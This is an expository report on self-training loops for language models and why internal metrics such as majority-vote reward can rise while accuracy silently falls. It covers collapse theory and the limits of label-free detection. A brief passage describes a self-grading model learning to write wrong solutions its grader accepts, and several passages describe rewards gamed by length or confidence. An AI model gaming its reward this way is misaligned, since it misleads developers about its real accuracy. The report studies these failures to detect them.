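# Detecting silent degradation in self-training loops without ground-truth labels

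## What a self-training loop is and what it measures about itself

In a self-training loop, a machine-learning model learns over repeated rounds from data or rewards that it produced itself. In each round, the model generates outputs, a rule scores or selects among them, and an update to the model's weights makes outputs like the chosen ones more probable. The next round starts from the updated model. Most recent work applies self-training loops to large language models, and much of it focuses on mathematics.

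These loops often work. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised an open seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2% without showing it any correct answers. But it is hard to tell when a loop has stopped working, because the scores it produces along the way come from the model being trained. Those scores can hold steady or rise while the model gets worse at the task, which is called silent degradation.

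Degradation would be easy to detect with ground-truth labels. A ground-truth label is the correct answer to an example, obtained from somewhere other than the model, such as a textbook's answer key or a biopsy result. Anyone who has labels for the training questions can grade the model each round and track its accuracy. People build self-training loops because they often don't have these labels. The usual reason is cost. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, give the examples of clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering, where labelling takes a lot of experts' time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that reliable labels become hard to get at any price once a model matches or passes human experts in a specialised field. Sometimes the answer arrives late. A prognosis can take months to prove right or wrong, and Chen, Wang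 and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe checking in robotics as expensive, noisy and slow.

Programming is the main exception. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a loop in which one model writes coding tasks and solves them. The loop uses code because a computer can run a program and check the result. This check stays the same as the model changes, and the loops covered in this report have no check like it.

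### One round, with one problem

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. The correct answer is 60, which is 50 even numbers plus 20 multiples of 5, minus the 10 numbers in both groups. It is easy to forget the subtraction and answer 70.

The round begins with the model answering the question eight times, the default in He and colleagues' experiments. A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the eight attempts differ. Suppose four give the answer 70, three give 60 and one gives 50.

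The loop then scores the attempts. It has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer, 70, as correct. A model's own answer that training treats as correct is called a pseudo-label. Each attempt that ends in 70 earns a reward of 1, and the other four earn 0.

The loop then updates the model, here by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward outputs more likely. In a common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the update depends on how far each reward is above or below its group's average, which here is 0.5. The update therefore makes the four attempts that did not account for the overlap more likely, and the three correct attempts and the stray 50 less likely. The loop does this for a batch of many questions, then starts again. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's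 current weights, so that its developers can go back if a later version turns out worse.

Suppose the same question later draws six answers of 70, one of 60 and one of 50. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, but the share of correct answers has fallen from three in eight to one in eight.

If 60 and 70 swap roles in the example, the update strengthens the right answer and the model improves, but the average reward again climbs from 0.5 to 0.75. The rewards alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A held-out set, which developers keep out of training and use only for measurement, could distinguish them if its answers are known. Old exam questions can serve this purpose even when the training questions have no known answers, though they measure a somewhat different task.

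### Four sources of the training signal

Self-training loops differ mainly in what they use in place of ground-truth labels. This can be the model's confidence, a vote among its answers, or its own grading of them. In a fourth kind of loop, the model also writes the questions.

Filtering by confidence comes from image classification. In *FixMatch* (2020), the model classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled photograph, and the loop keeps the most probable class as a pseudo-label only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which *Dash* (2021) gives as 0.95. The model then trains to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy. As training goes on, the model grows more confident and more pseudo-labels pass. *FixMatch* presents this as a natural curriculum that requires nothing extra. It may be one, but the pass rate would also rise if the model became overconfident. *MarginMatch*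 (2023) shows photographs that passed the threshold with wrong labels. Some language-model versions drop the threshold and reward confidence directly. One such reward, self-certainty, listed by He and colleagues, measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform.

The worked example uses majority-vote reward, whose standard form is *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions with the answers hidden, so the jump to 40.2% is a gain on questions it had trained on. Scores on other benchmarks rose too. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays. It also tends to shift probability towards answers that were already likely, an effect called sharpening.

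For essays and open-ended requests, the model can judge its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four responses to each prompt and score each one from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. Because the scores varied, they averaged three for each response. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a training pair unless they tied, and the update shifted probability from the lower-scoring response towards the higher-scoring one. Over three iterations, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, as judged by GPT-4.

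That result doesn't carry over to every model and task. Fang and colleagues ran a version of the method, with a rubric adapted to mathematics, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark started at 47.6% and fell to 42.4%, 38.3% and 32.7% over three iterations. A larger Qwen model's accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 71.6%. The researchers suspect that small models make poor judges. That seems right, but two models are weak evidence for a rule about size.

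The questioner–solver loop removes the need for a supply of questions. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *R-Zero*, two copies of one base model take different roles. A Challenger writes mathematics problems, and a Solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the Solver's most common answer, the Challenger's reward for the problem is

1 − 2 |p − ½|

before a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward peaks at 1 when half the answers agree and falls to 0 when all of them do, so it favours problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The loop keeps a problem if between three and seven of the ten answers match the majority, and the Solver then trains on it with majority-vote reward. What is new is the source of the questions; the substitute for an answer key is still a vote. The reward has lasted: *Learning What to Practice* (2026) still uses it.

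Real systems mix these arrangements. *SeRL* combines majority voting with questions the model writes itself, starting from 500 seed problems. *J-Zero* (2026) puts a questioner, a solver and a judge in one loop.

Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, code execution, learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence and self-agreement, which they describe as the easiest to obtain and the easiest to game. They noticed this pattern across the literature but did not measure it. A self-rewarding model is hard to place in the ranking because its learned judge shares every weight with the writer. Where the judge misses the same errors as the writer, the loop rewards the mistakes that the model makes with the most confidence.

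### The numbers that a loop logs

An internal metric is any score the loop computes from its own outputs. Zuo and colleagues list three they used to follow training and choose a checkpoint: the majority-vote reward, the majority ratio, and entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is as it generates. They also list three other metrics that require the true answer, which they could compute only because the benchmarks came with answer keys.

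| Logged number | What it measures | Earlier round | Later round | Needs the true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | Average reward for matching the most common answer | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| Majority ratio | Share of attempts that give the most common answer | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| Label accuracy | Share of pseudo-labels that are correct | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reward accuracy | Share of rewards that an answer key would also have given | 0.125 | 0.125 | Yes |
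| Ground-truth ratio | Share of attempts that give the correct answer | 0.375 | 0.125 | Yes |

The top two rows always contain the same number. An attempt earns 1 exactly when it matches the majority, so the average reward over a set of attempts equals the majority's share of them. Someone who sees both curves rise on a dashboard may mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

A confidence-filtered loop can also log the share of pseudo-labels that pass the threshold, and a self-rewarding loop can log the average score the model gives itself. Developers commonly log response length too. All of these measures come from the model's own outputs. Developers can also add an outside comparison. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a different company's model, compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the previous one.

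*R-Zero* calls the quantity p "empirical accuracy", but p measures only agreement with the Solver's own majority answer. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each of three rounds, and found 79% correct in the first, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. They assumed GPT-4o was always right, so some of the fall may reflect its own errors on harder questions. Still, a fall of 16 points is hard to attribute to sampling noise. p could not have revealed it, because the filter keeps p between 0.3 and 0.7 for every problem that enters training, whether or not the majority answer is correct.

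Internal metrics can also give a false alarm. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a questioner–solver loop built on the *R-Zero* code. The solver's "accuracy reward" drops sharply each time a fresh batch of questions arrives. The paper attributes these drops to harder questions, so they don't necessarily mean that the model has become worse.

When a model's errors are scattered, even a wrong pseudo-label can produce mostly correct rewards. Zuo and colleagues found that early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. The most common answer made up just 16.6% of the base model's output, so most attempts were wrong, differed from the wrong pseudo-label, and correctly received a reward of 0. Scattered errors still do some harm, because whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a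 wrong answer. In the worked example, the errors instead cluster on one tempting answer, and seven of the eight rewards are wrong. The majority ratio shows whether answers are scattered or clustered, but not whether a cluster has formed around the right answer.

### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

Image researchers encountered this problem before it became a popular topic in language modeling. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) uses "confirmation bias" to mean overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. The network trains on its own wrong prediction as if it were a label, becomes more confident in it, and so becomes harder to correct.

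They demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. Plain pseudo-labelling gave high training accuracy but an error of 11.40% on validation images. Mixup, which reduces overconfidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, cut the error to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, mixup was not enough, and the error was 32.10%. They addressed this by guaranteeing a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every training batch, which is impossible in a loop that has no correct labels.

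The same mechanism occurs in majority-vote training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the vote with each round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool before they count. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) states that the field still lacks a formal framework for determining when such pseudo-labels are reliable.

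## How internal scores rise while accuracy falls

Silent degradation, in which a model gets worse while its internal metrics look healthy, is easy to confuse with a plateau, the loss of rare content, or ordinary forgetting.

On a plateau, accuracy stops improving but doesn't fall. The reward may keep climbing, because a model can become more consistent without getting more answers right. A plateau and a decline can produce the same reward curve, so telling them apart requires some measure of accuracy.

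Recursive training, in which each new model learns from text the previous model generated, gradually loses rare content. If a fact appears on average once in 10,000 generated passages, a sample of 10,000 passages has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a successor trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from. This loss can happen without any reward. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, treats it as related to the collapse of majority-vote training but distinct from it, because in majority-vote training the reward shifts as the model changes.

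Ordinary forgetting is the loss of skills that the training data doesn't exercise, such as a model's French getting worse while it trains on algebra. Correct labels don't prevent it, so a developer can estimate how much forgetting occurs by training a second copy on the same questions with correct labels. If only the copy trained without them gets worse, forgetting is a poor explanation.

### One question, four updates

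He and colleagues derive what majority-vote reward does to the answers to a single question. They begin with a standard objective in reinforcement learning: maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the second term is a penalty for change, and β sets its strength. The distribution that maximises this objective has a known form:

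new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Because the majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, a full update multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the update and p′ is its probability afterwards, then

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

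So each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

For example, if β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. On one question, a wrong answer might have 40% of the probability and the right answer 30%, with various other wrong answers sharing the remaining 30%.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
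|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The logged reward rises from 0.40 to 0.97 while accuracy on the question falls from 30% to about 1%. If the right answer had been the one that started at 40%, accuracy would have risen to 97%.

Actual training takes one gradient step per round, which goes only part of the way to the full update but in the same direction. He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 benchmark problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the attempts and had more than 98% by step 50. No other answer took over on any of the problems.

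That stability is partly due to the number of attempts in each vote. With the usual eight attempts, the right answer in the table would get more votes than the wrong one only about three times in ten at the start, so luck in the first few rounds can decide a close question.

The calculation also uses the current model as the reference in every round. If the penalty measured distance from the original model instead, and the majority answer never changed, the optimum in this example would stay at 64% however long training ran. This gives less protection when β is small. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and one full update raises the wrong answer from 40% to above 99.9%.

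### Rise and fall in long runs

He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from majority votes and the other from the true answers. They tested both on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 solutions to each problem.

Early on, the majority-vote copy matched or beat the copy that had the answer key. With further training, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on the competition problems fell, and so did its reward accuracy (agreement with an answer key).

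To test whether bad settings caused the decline, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty strength and number of attempts per question across five internal rewards. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all eventually led to it. A longer run that combined the most stabilising settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

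The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses shorter and more confident. That probability is a product over tokens, so at 0.9 per token a 10-token response scores about 0.35 and a 100-token response scores less than 0.0001. Two rewards based on low entropy led to repetitive text, since a model can lower its average uncertainty by padding a response with predictable tokens.

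The results of He and colleagues don't fully support their claim that eventual collapse is inevitable. Under majority voting, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to almost zero reward accuracy by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B did so by step 40. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is the same size as Qwen2.5-1.5B but had already trained on worked reasoning, stayed above 0.8 for the whole run, though it might have collapsed later. The runs do show that the starting model matters a great deal and that collapse is common among small models on this kind of data.

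The paper turns this variation into a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Across seven models, later collapse correlated with larger gains from ordinary training on true answers. The paper lists the measure as needing no ground truth, which seems to be a mistake, since reward accuracy can't be calculated without it. A team with no labels therefore couldn't use this measure to tell when a run collapsed.

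Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found much the same with rewards for certainty and brevity. Every reward eventually led to collapse on validation data, so the researchers stopped each run at its peak validation accuracy, which again requires labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start under all of the rewards. But on Qwen3-8B, a reward that only penalised length raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% from training on true answers. Because the length of a response doesn't directly indicate whether its answer is right, an early gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a loop's reward tracks correctness.

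### Why sharpening alone does not explain the fall

The calculation for one question explains how a wrong answer can become the model's usual answer to that question, but not why average accuracy should fall below its starting level.

Suppose a loop trains on 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model gives the right answer 50% of the time, more often than any other answer. The other 40 resemble the question in the table, with the right answer at 30% and a wrong one at 40%. The average accuracy of a single attempt is 42%. If training sharpens the model until it always gives the answer that was most common at the start, and no question affects another, accuracy rises to 100% on the first 60 questions and falls to zero on the other 40. The average therefore rises to 60%, the same accuracy that majority voting had before training.

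In general, isolated sharpening moves accuracy towards majority-vote accuracy, which is usually much higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. Accuracy would fall if the vote did worse, as it would in a set made up entirely of questions like the one in the table. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports 32.7% on MATH-500 for single answers from one small Qwen model and 65.0% for a vote among 16. Isolated sharpening of that model should roughly double its accuracy and then stop. It should never bring reward accuracy close to zero across a whole dataset, and it could not change accuracy on competition problems outside the training set, where He and colleagues observed the decline. Both effects require training on one problem to change the answers to others.

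He and colleagues found direct evidence of both effects. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy-based reward instead of majority voting. In 22 runs, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In the other three, the top answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. They then trained the model separately on each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong attempts, and tested it on two problems it had not trained on. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. Training on one problem can therefore improve answers to others, even when it reinforces a wrong answer to the training problem.

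Whether training remains stable seems to depend on how many problems are in the set. He and colleagues used majority voting to train for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but in runs on 512 or more, reward rose while accuracy fell. Across three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable.

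They even chose 32 problems for which almost all of the initial majority answers were wrong. After about 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct and the reward was approaching its maximum, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up. Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the 32-problem model had moved about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the 512-problem model. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show why more problems should push the model in a harmful direction.

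### How problems pull one another towards the same answer

A model can maximize the majority-vote reward without doing any mathematics. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a model that answered "0" to every problem would win every vote unanimously. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Ding, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) observed a model collapse in practice to giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening each problem's answers in isolation can't produce this, because it would leave each problem with whichever answer was most common at the start.

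Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. The simplest version of the theory has N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly the common part acts. In a language model, v could be a leaning towards a particular number or answer format. Each update averages over problems, so uᵢ receives only a 1/N share of the training signal. The common part v collects a contribution from every problem.

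If the problems lean in different directions, their contributions to v cancel. The question is what happens when chance disturbs the balance. With votes among three attempts, the average push on a problem's log-odds is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. Take two problems, one at 60% plus and the other at 40%. Their pushes are equal and opposite, at 0.048 each. Now let a small common shift move them to 65% and 45%. The first pushes towards plus with 0.068, and the second pushes back with only 0.025, so the shift grows. If the two problems start at 90% and 10%, a similar shift takes them to about 92% and 12.5%. The pushes are then 0.062 and 0.082, and the shift shrinks. The boundary lies at about 21% and 79%. Undecided problems amplify a common drift, and confident ones resist it.

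This sets up a race. Each problem is sharpening towards its own answer and will eventually leave the unstable range, but the more problems there are, the longer this takes. The common drift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger training set gives it more time, and beyond a critical number of problems it wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the drift, F(a) is the push at the problems' initial confidence a, and F* is the largest value the push can reach, about 0.096. Ding found that one fitted number, 2.64, could replace the numerator across many simulations. With λ = 0.1 and problems that start at 62% or 38%, the formula predicts a threshold of about 514 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. With fewer problems than the threshold, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached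 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, the chance level for two answers.

Simulating a theory's own equations can only check its algebra. Ding ran a better test on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three, and it trained briefly with labels and then on its own votes. Ding compared an ordinary version with one designed to cancel any shift common to all inputs. The version with cancellation did not collapse in any of 168 runs. When Ding added a sufficiently strong common bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is very strong evidence that a common bias causes collapse in this network.

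Predicting collapse in advance was less successful. Measurements taken before label-free training ranked the runs by risk fairly accurately, but yes-or-no forecasts based on them were right in 71% of cases, slightly worse than the 73% from always guessing "collapse". One network that the theory rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the claim that this mechanism explains He and colleagues' threshold is still a hypothesis. It is a good hypothesis because it predicts both the dependence on dataset size and the greater fragility of uncertain models.

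The theory suggests a remedy: adding a bonus for keeping a varied mix of answers across problems. In the simulations, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus and none of 24 did once it was strong enough, but accuracy on new problems still fell to about chance. The network confidently gave a balanced mix of plus and minus answers, using a rule unrelated to the sums. Ding traces this to other shared directions, which shift the answers to many problems at once while keeping the overall mix even. The bonus blocked only the strongest direction, and another took over. Monitoring the mix of answers for falling diversity, a warning sign discussed in a later section, would not have revealed these failures.

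### When wrong votes do little harm

Shared parameters can also make wrong votes harmless. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue for examining the update from a whole batch of questions. They measured three models with batches of 64 to 128 questions and found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions in the batch. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question and matters mainly if the errors from many wrong labels push the update in the same direction.

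One study used the same responses from five models to compare the update that majority votes would produce with the one that true answers would produce. It measured how closely the updates' directions matched by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After a correction for the randomness of which questions are in the batch, the cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013, with sampling error accounting for values above 1. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

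The share of wrong labels is by itself a poor measure of how much damage they do. Randomly flipping about 20% of the rewards from the true labels left the corrected cosine at 1.01. Flipping the same share by a rule that took reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones cut the cosine to 0.29. Flipping about 31% by this rule produced a direction that pointed slightly away from the correct one.

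The benefit carried over to problems the model had not trained on, which isolated sharpening could not explain. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66. Resampling alone would have corrected about a third as many.

Wilson and colleagues' runs were much shorter than the ones that collapsed for He and colleagues, so the results are hard to compare directly. Theirs covered 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), while the most stable run of He and colleagues went through its 17,000 problems about four times. Wilson and colleagues also found that, over nine steps, the errors from successive updates added up slightly faster than they would have if their directions were unrelated. Majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5% when the model was trained with an answer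 key, but only to 77.2% without one. The most likely explanation is that wrong votes mostly cancel early in training and a small shared error accumulates later. No one has yet tracked the direction of the errors all the way into a collapse.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that the majority vote is wrong far more often on harder questions. This is a concern for questioner–solver loops such as *R-Zero*, which are designed to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability. Mathematics benchmarks may also make majority-vote training look better than it is. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the model's attempts and those that passed counted for more in the vote.

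## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about accuracy

Majority-vote reward rises both in runs that improve and in runs that collapse, so it can't distinguish them. A developer without labels also has every question, every answer the model gave, the model's confidence in each answer, and the activations inside the network. But it can be proved that no calculation on this data can determine in every case whether accuracy is falling.

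### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 photographs of moles into benign and malignant, and trains on its own diagnoses for ten rounds. Nobody has biopsied the moles. Between the first round and the tenth, the model changes its diagnosis on 100 photographs. Of the 900 diagnoses it keeps, 800 are right.

In world A, the new diagnosis is right on all 100 changed photographs, so accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%. In world B, the old diagnosis was right on all 100, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. The loop never uses a biopsy result, so the photographs, diagnoses, confidence scores, weights and reward curves are identical in both worlds.

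The argument against a universal detector then runs as follows:

1. A label-free detector decides whether to raise an alarm using only the inputs and what the models compute from them.
2. Worlds A and B are both possible, and these data are the same in both.
3. The same calculation on the same data gives the same result.
4. Therefore the detector raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If it raises one in both, the alarm in world A is false. If it stays silent in both, it misses the decline in world B.

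Randomizing the detector doesn't help. It would still raise an alarm with the same probability q in both worlds, so its chance of error would be q in world A and 1 − q in world B. These add up to 1, the same as for a coin toss.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs is not enough to establish whether a model is still accurate, because they reveal which inputs occur but not which labels go with them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. When two different labellings are consistent with the same unlabelled data, a classifier can reliably include the correct label under both, but only by returning needlessly large sets under one of them. Similarly, a detector that always raises an alarm would catch every decline but could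 not distinguish decline from normal performance.

Strictly speaking, premise 2 fails for mathematics, where the correct answer is the same in every possible world. For example, 60 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. A detector that could work this out would catch a model that answers 70, but it would be producing the ground-truth label itself. In mathematics, the argument therefore rules out only detectors that have no mathematical knowledge of their own.

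### The formal result

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a developer who knows the full distribution of inputs and labels in one setting, but only the distribution of inputs in a second. This is much more than developers know in most self-training loops. The paper proves that the developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the second setting if and only if the developer's assumptions leave just one possible relation between inputs and correct labels there. If two relations remain possible, some classifier would have a different accuracy under each. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works in all cases without assumptions about the classifier or about how the data changed.

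A medical test shows how much can depend on the assumption. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a disease and 40% of people who don't. At one clinic half the patients have the disease, so the test flags 65% of them and is right about 75%. At a second clinic the test flags 80% of patients. There are two natural explanations:

- The disease is more common at the second clinic, and the test responds to sick and healthy people as before. Then 80% of the patients are sick, and the test is right about 84% of them.
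- Each result means what it meant before, so the same share of flagged patients are sick, but more patients are of the kind that the test flags. Then the test is right about 72.5%.

Statisticians call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. The observations are the same in both cases, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. For a similar example with bell curves, Garg and colleagues prove that any method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other.

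Their theorem concerns changing data, whereas in many self-training loops the questions stay the same and the model changes. A developer who has labelled questions from the same source as the training questions can grade each checkpoint on them, so the theorem is no obstacle. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) restates the standard result that a fresh random sample of labelled examples is enough to estimate any model's accuracy. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the desired margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many.

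The sample has to be fresh, though. Talwar proves that if the model may have trained on the test examples, its answers to them give a reliable estimate only when a small number of distinct inputs make up most of what the model will face. This could be true of a transit company's chatbot, since many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass, but it is unlikely for competition mathematics.

### What the argument leaves open

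The argument rules out a detector that works in every case, but a less general one could still be useful. World B is possible, but a developer also needs to know how likely it is, which depends on how real models fail.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a reason to expect real errors to have structure. They consider all the reasonably simple rules that fit the labels a developer already has. If the classifier would have low error under all of them, its error is probably low, because otherwise the true rule would have to be very complicated. This argument relies on a preference for simplicity, which can fail, as can most scientific inference. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, assume more specifically that the labels and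 a few features of the data may change, but everything else keeps its relation to them. If the remaining features differ enough between labels, the unlabelled data determine the accuracy.

Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data often work. Garg and colleagues' estimator, which uses the model's confidence, was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet photographs, but by 18.3 points on a benchmark of inanimate objects that included subtypes absent from training. Rosenfeld and Garg found that estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and that their errors are largest when accuracy is lowest. They argue that anyone who uses such a method assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that whatever made it work in past experiments will hold again.

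A few conclusions about accuracy need almost no assumptions. If two graders disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to whole sets of grades. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of people had each judged 25 pairs of chatbot responses, choosing the first response, the second or a tie. An exhaustive search found no mix of correct verdicts under which both graders could be more than 50% accurate on all three kinds of verdict. An alarm based on this logic is never false, provided that a correct answer exists. But it doesn't identify which grader is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the graders make the same mistake.

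The same logic sets an upper limit on a model's accuracy without needing any labels. In the divisibility example, four of the eight attempts gave the most common answer, 70. Since only one answer can be right, at most half of the attempts were correct. In general, accuracy on a question can't exceed the majority ratio.

### The assumption behind each signal

A detector has to rule out world B somehow, and the signals in later sections do so with different assumptions.

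| Signal | Assumption | What comes from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Errors lower the model's confidence | Nothing, or some labelled examples to set the scale |
| Entropy and diversity | Degradation narrows the range of outputs | Nothing |
| Network internals | Degradation changes the geometry of the network's activations | Nothing |
| Consistency tests | Errors break logical rules that link correct answers | The rules |
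| Independent models | Other models make different errors | What those models learned elsewhere |
| Drift alarms | Harmful changes alter the distribution of inputs or outputs | A record from a period of known quality |
| Human audits | The graders are right and the sample is random | New correct answers |
| Held-out tests | Accuracy on the test moves with accuracy on the task | Existing correct answers |

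The first two assumptions can conflict. When a model's outputs become more concentrated, a confidence-based estimate of accuracy rises, while a diversity monitor flags the same change as a possible problem. Sharpening concentrates outputs whether the answers it makes more likely are right or wrong.

Some of these assumptions can be stated precisely. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, a 2021 paper, notes that a model's average confidence approximates its accuracy if the model is well calibrated on the data being assessed. A group of other models can reveal a model's errors only if they rarely err where it is right and mostly disagree with it where it is wrong. Checking either condition directly requires labels.

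Outside information reveals much less about accuracy when its reliability is unknown. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a model's answers. If the grader is perfect, 70% of the answers are correct. But the acceptance rate would be the same if only 25% were correct and the grader accepted all of those and 60% of the wrong ones. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that one annotator of unknown reliability generally leaves a model's true calibration error undetermined, and that adding a second doesn't generally solve the problem. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) points out a similar limitation of unlabelled benchmark scores, which determine neither the tests' error rates nor how strongly their errors are correlated.

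A few known answers can keep a self-training loop from collapsing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a loop in which the model graded its own solutions. After long training, accuracy dropped sharply while reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its grader accepted. Giving the grader the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The labels were used for prevention rather than detection, but the result suggests that developers should try hard to get even a few labels before relying on signals that use none.

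### Why self-training strains these assumptions

When only the inputs change, a developer can measure how often the fixed model is right at 90% confidence, and then has to determine whether that figure holds for the new inputs. In a self-training loop, the model also changes, so the figure describes an earlier checkpoint and becomes more outdated with each update.

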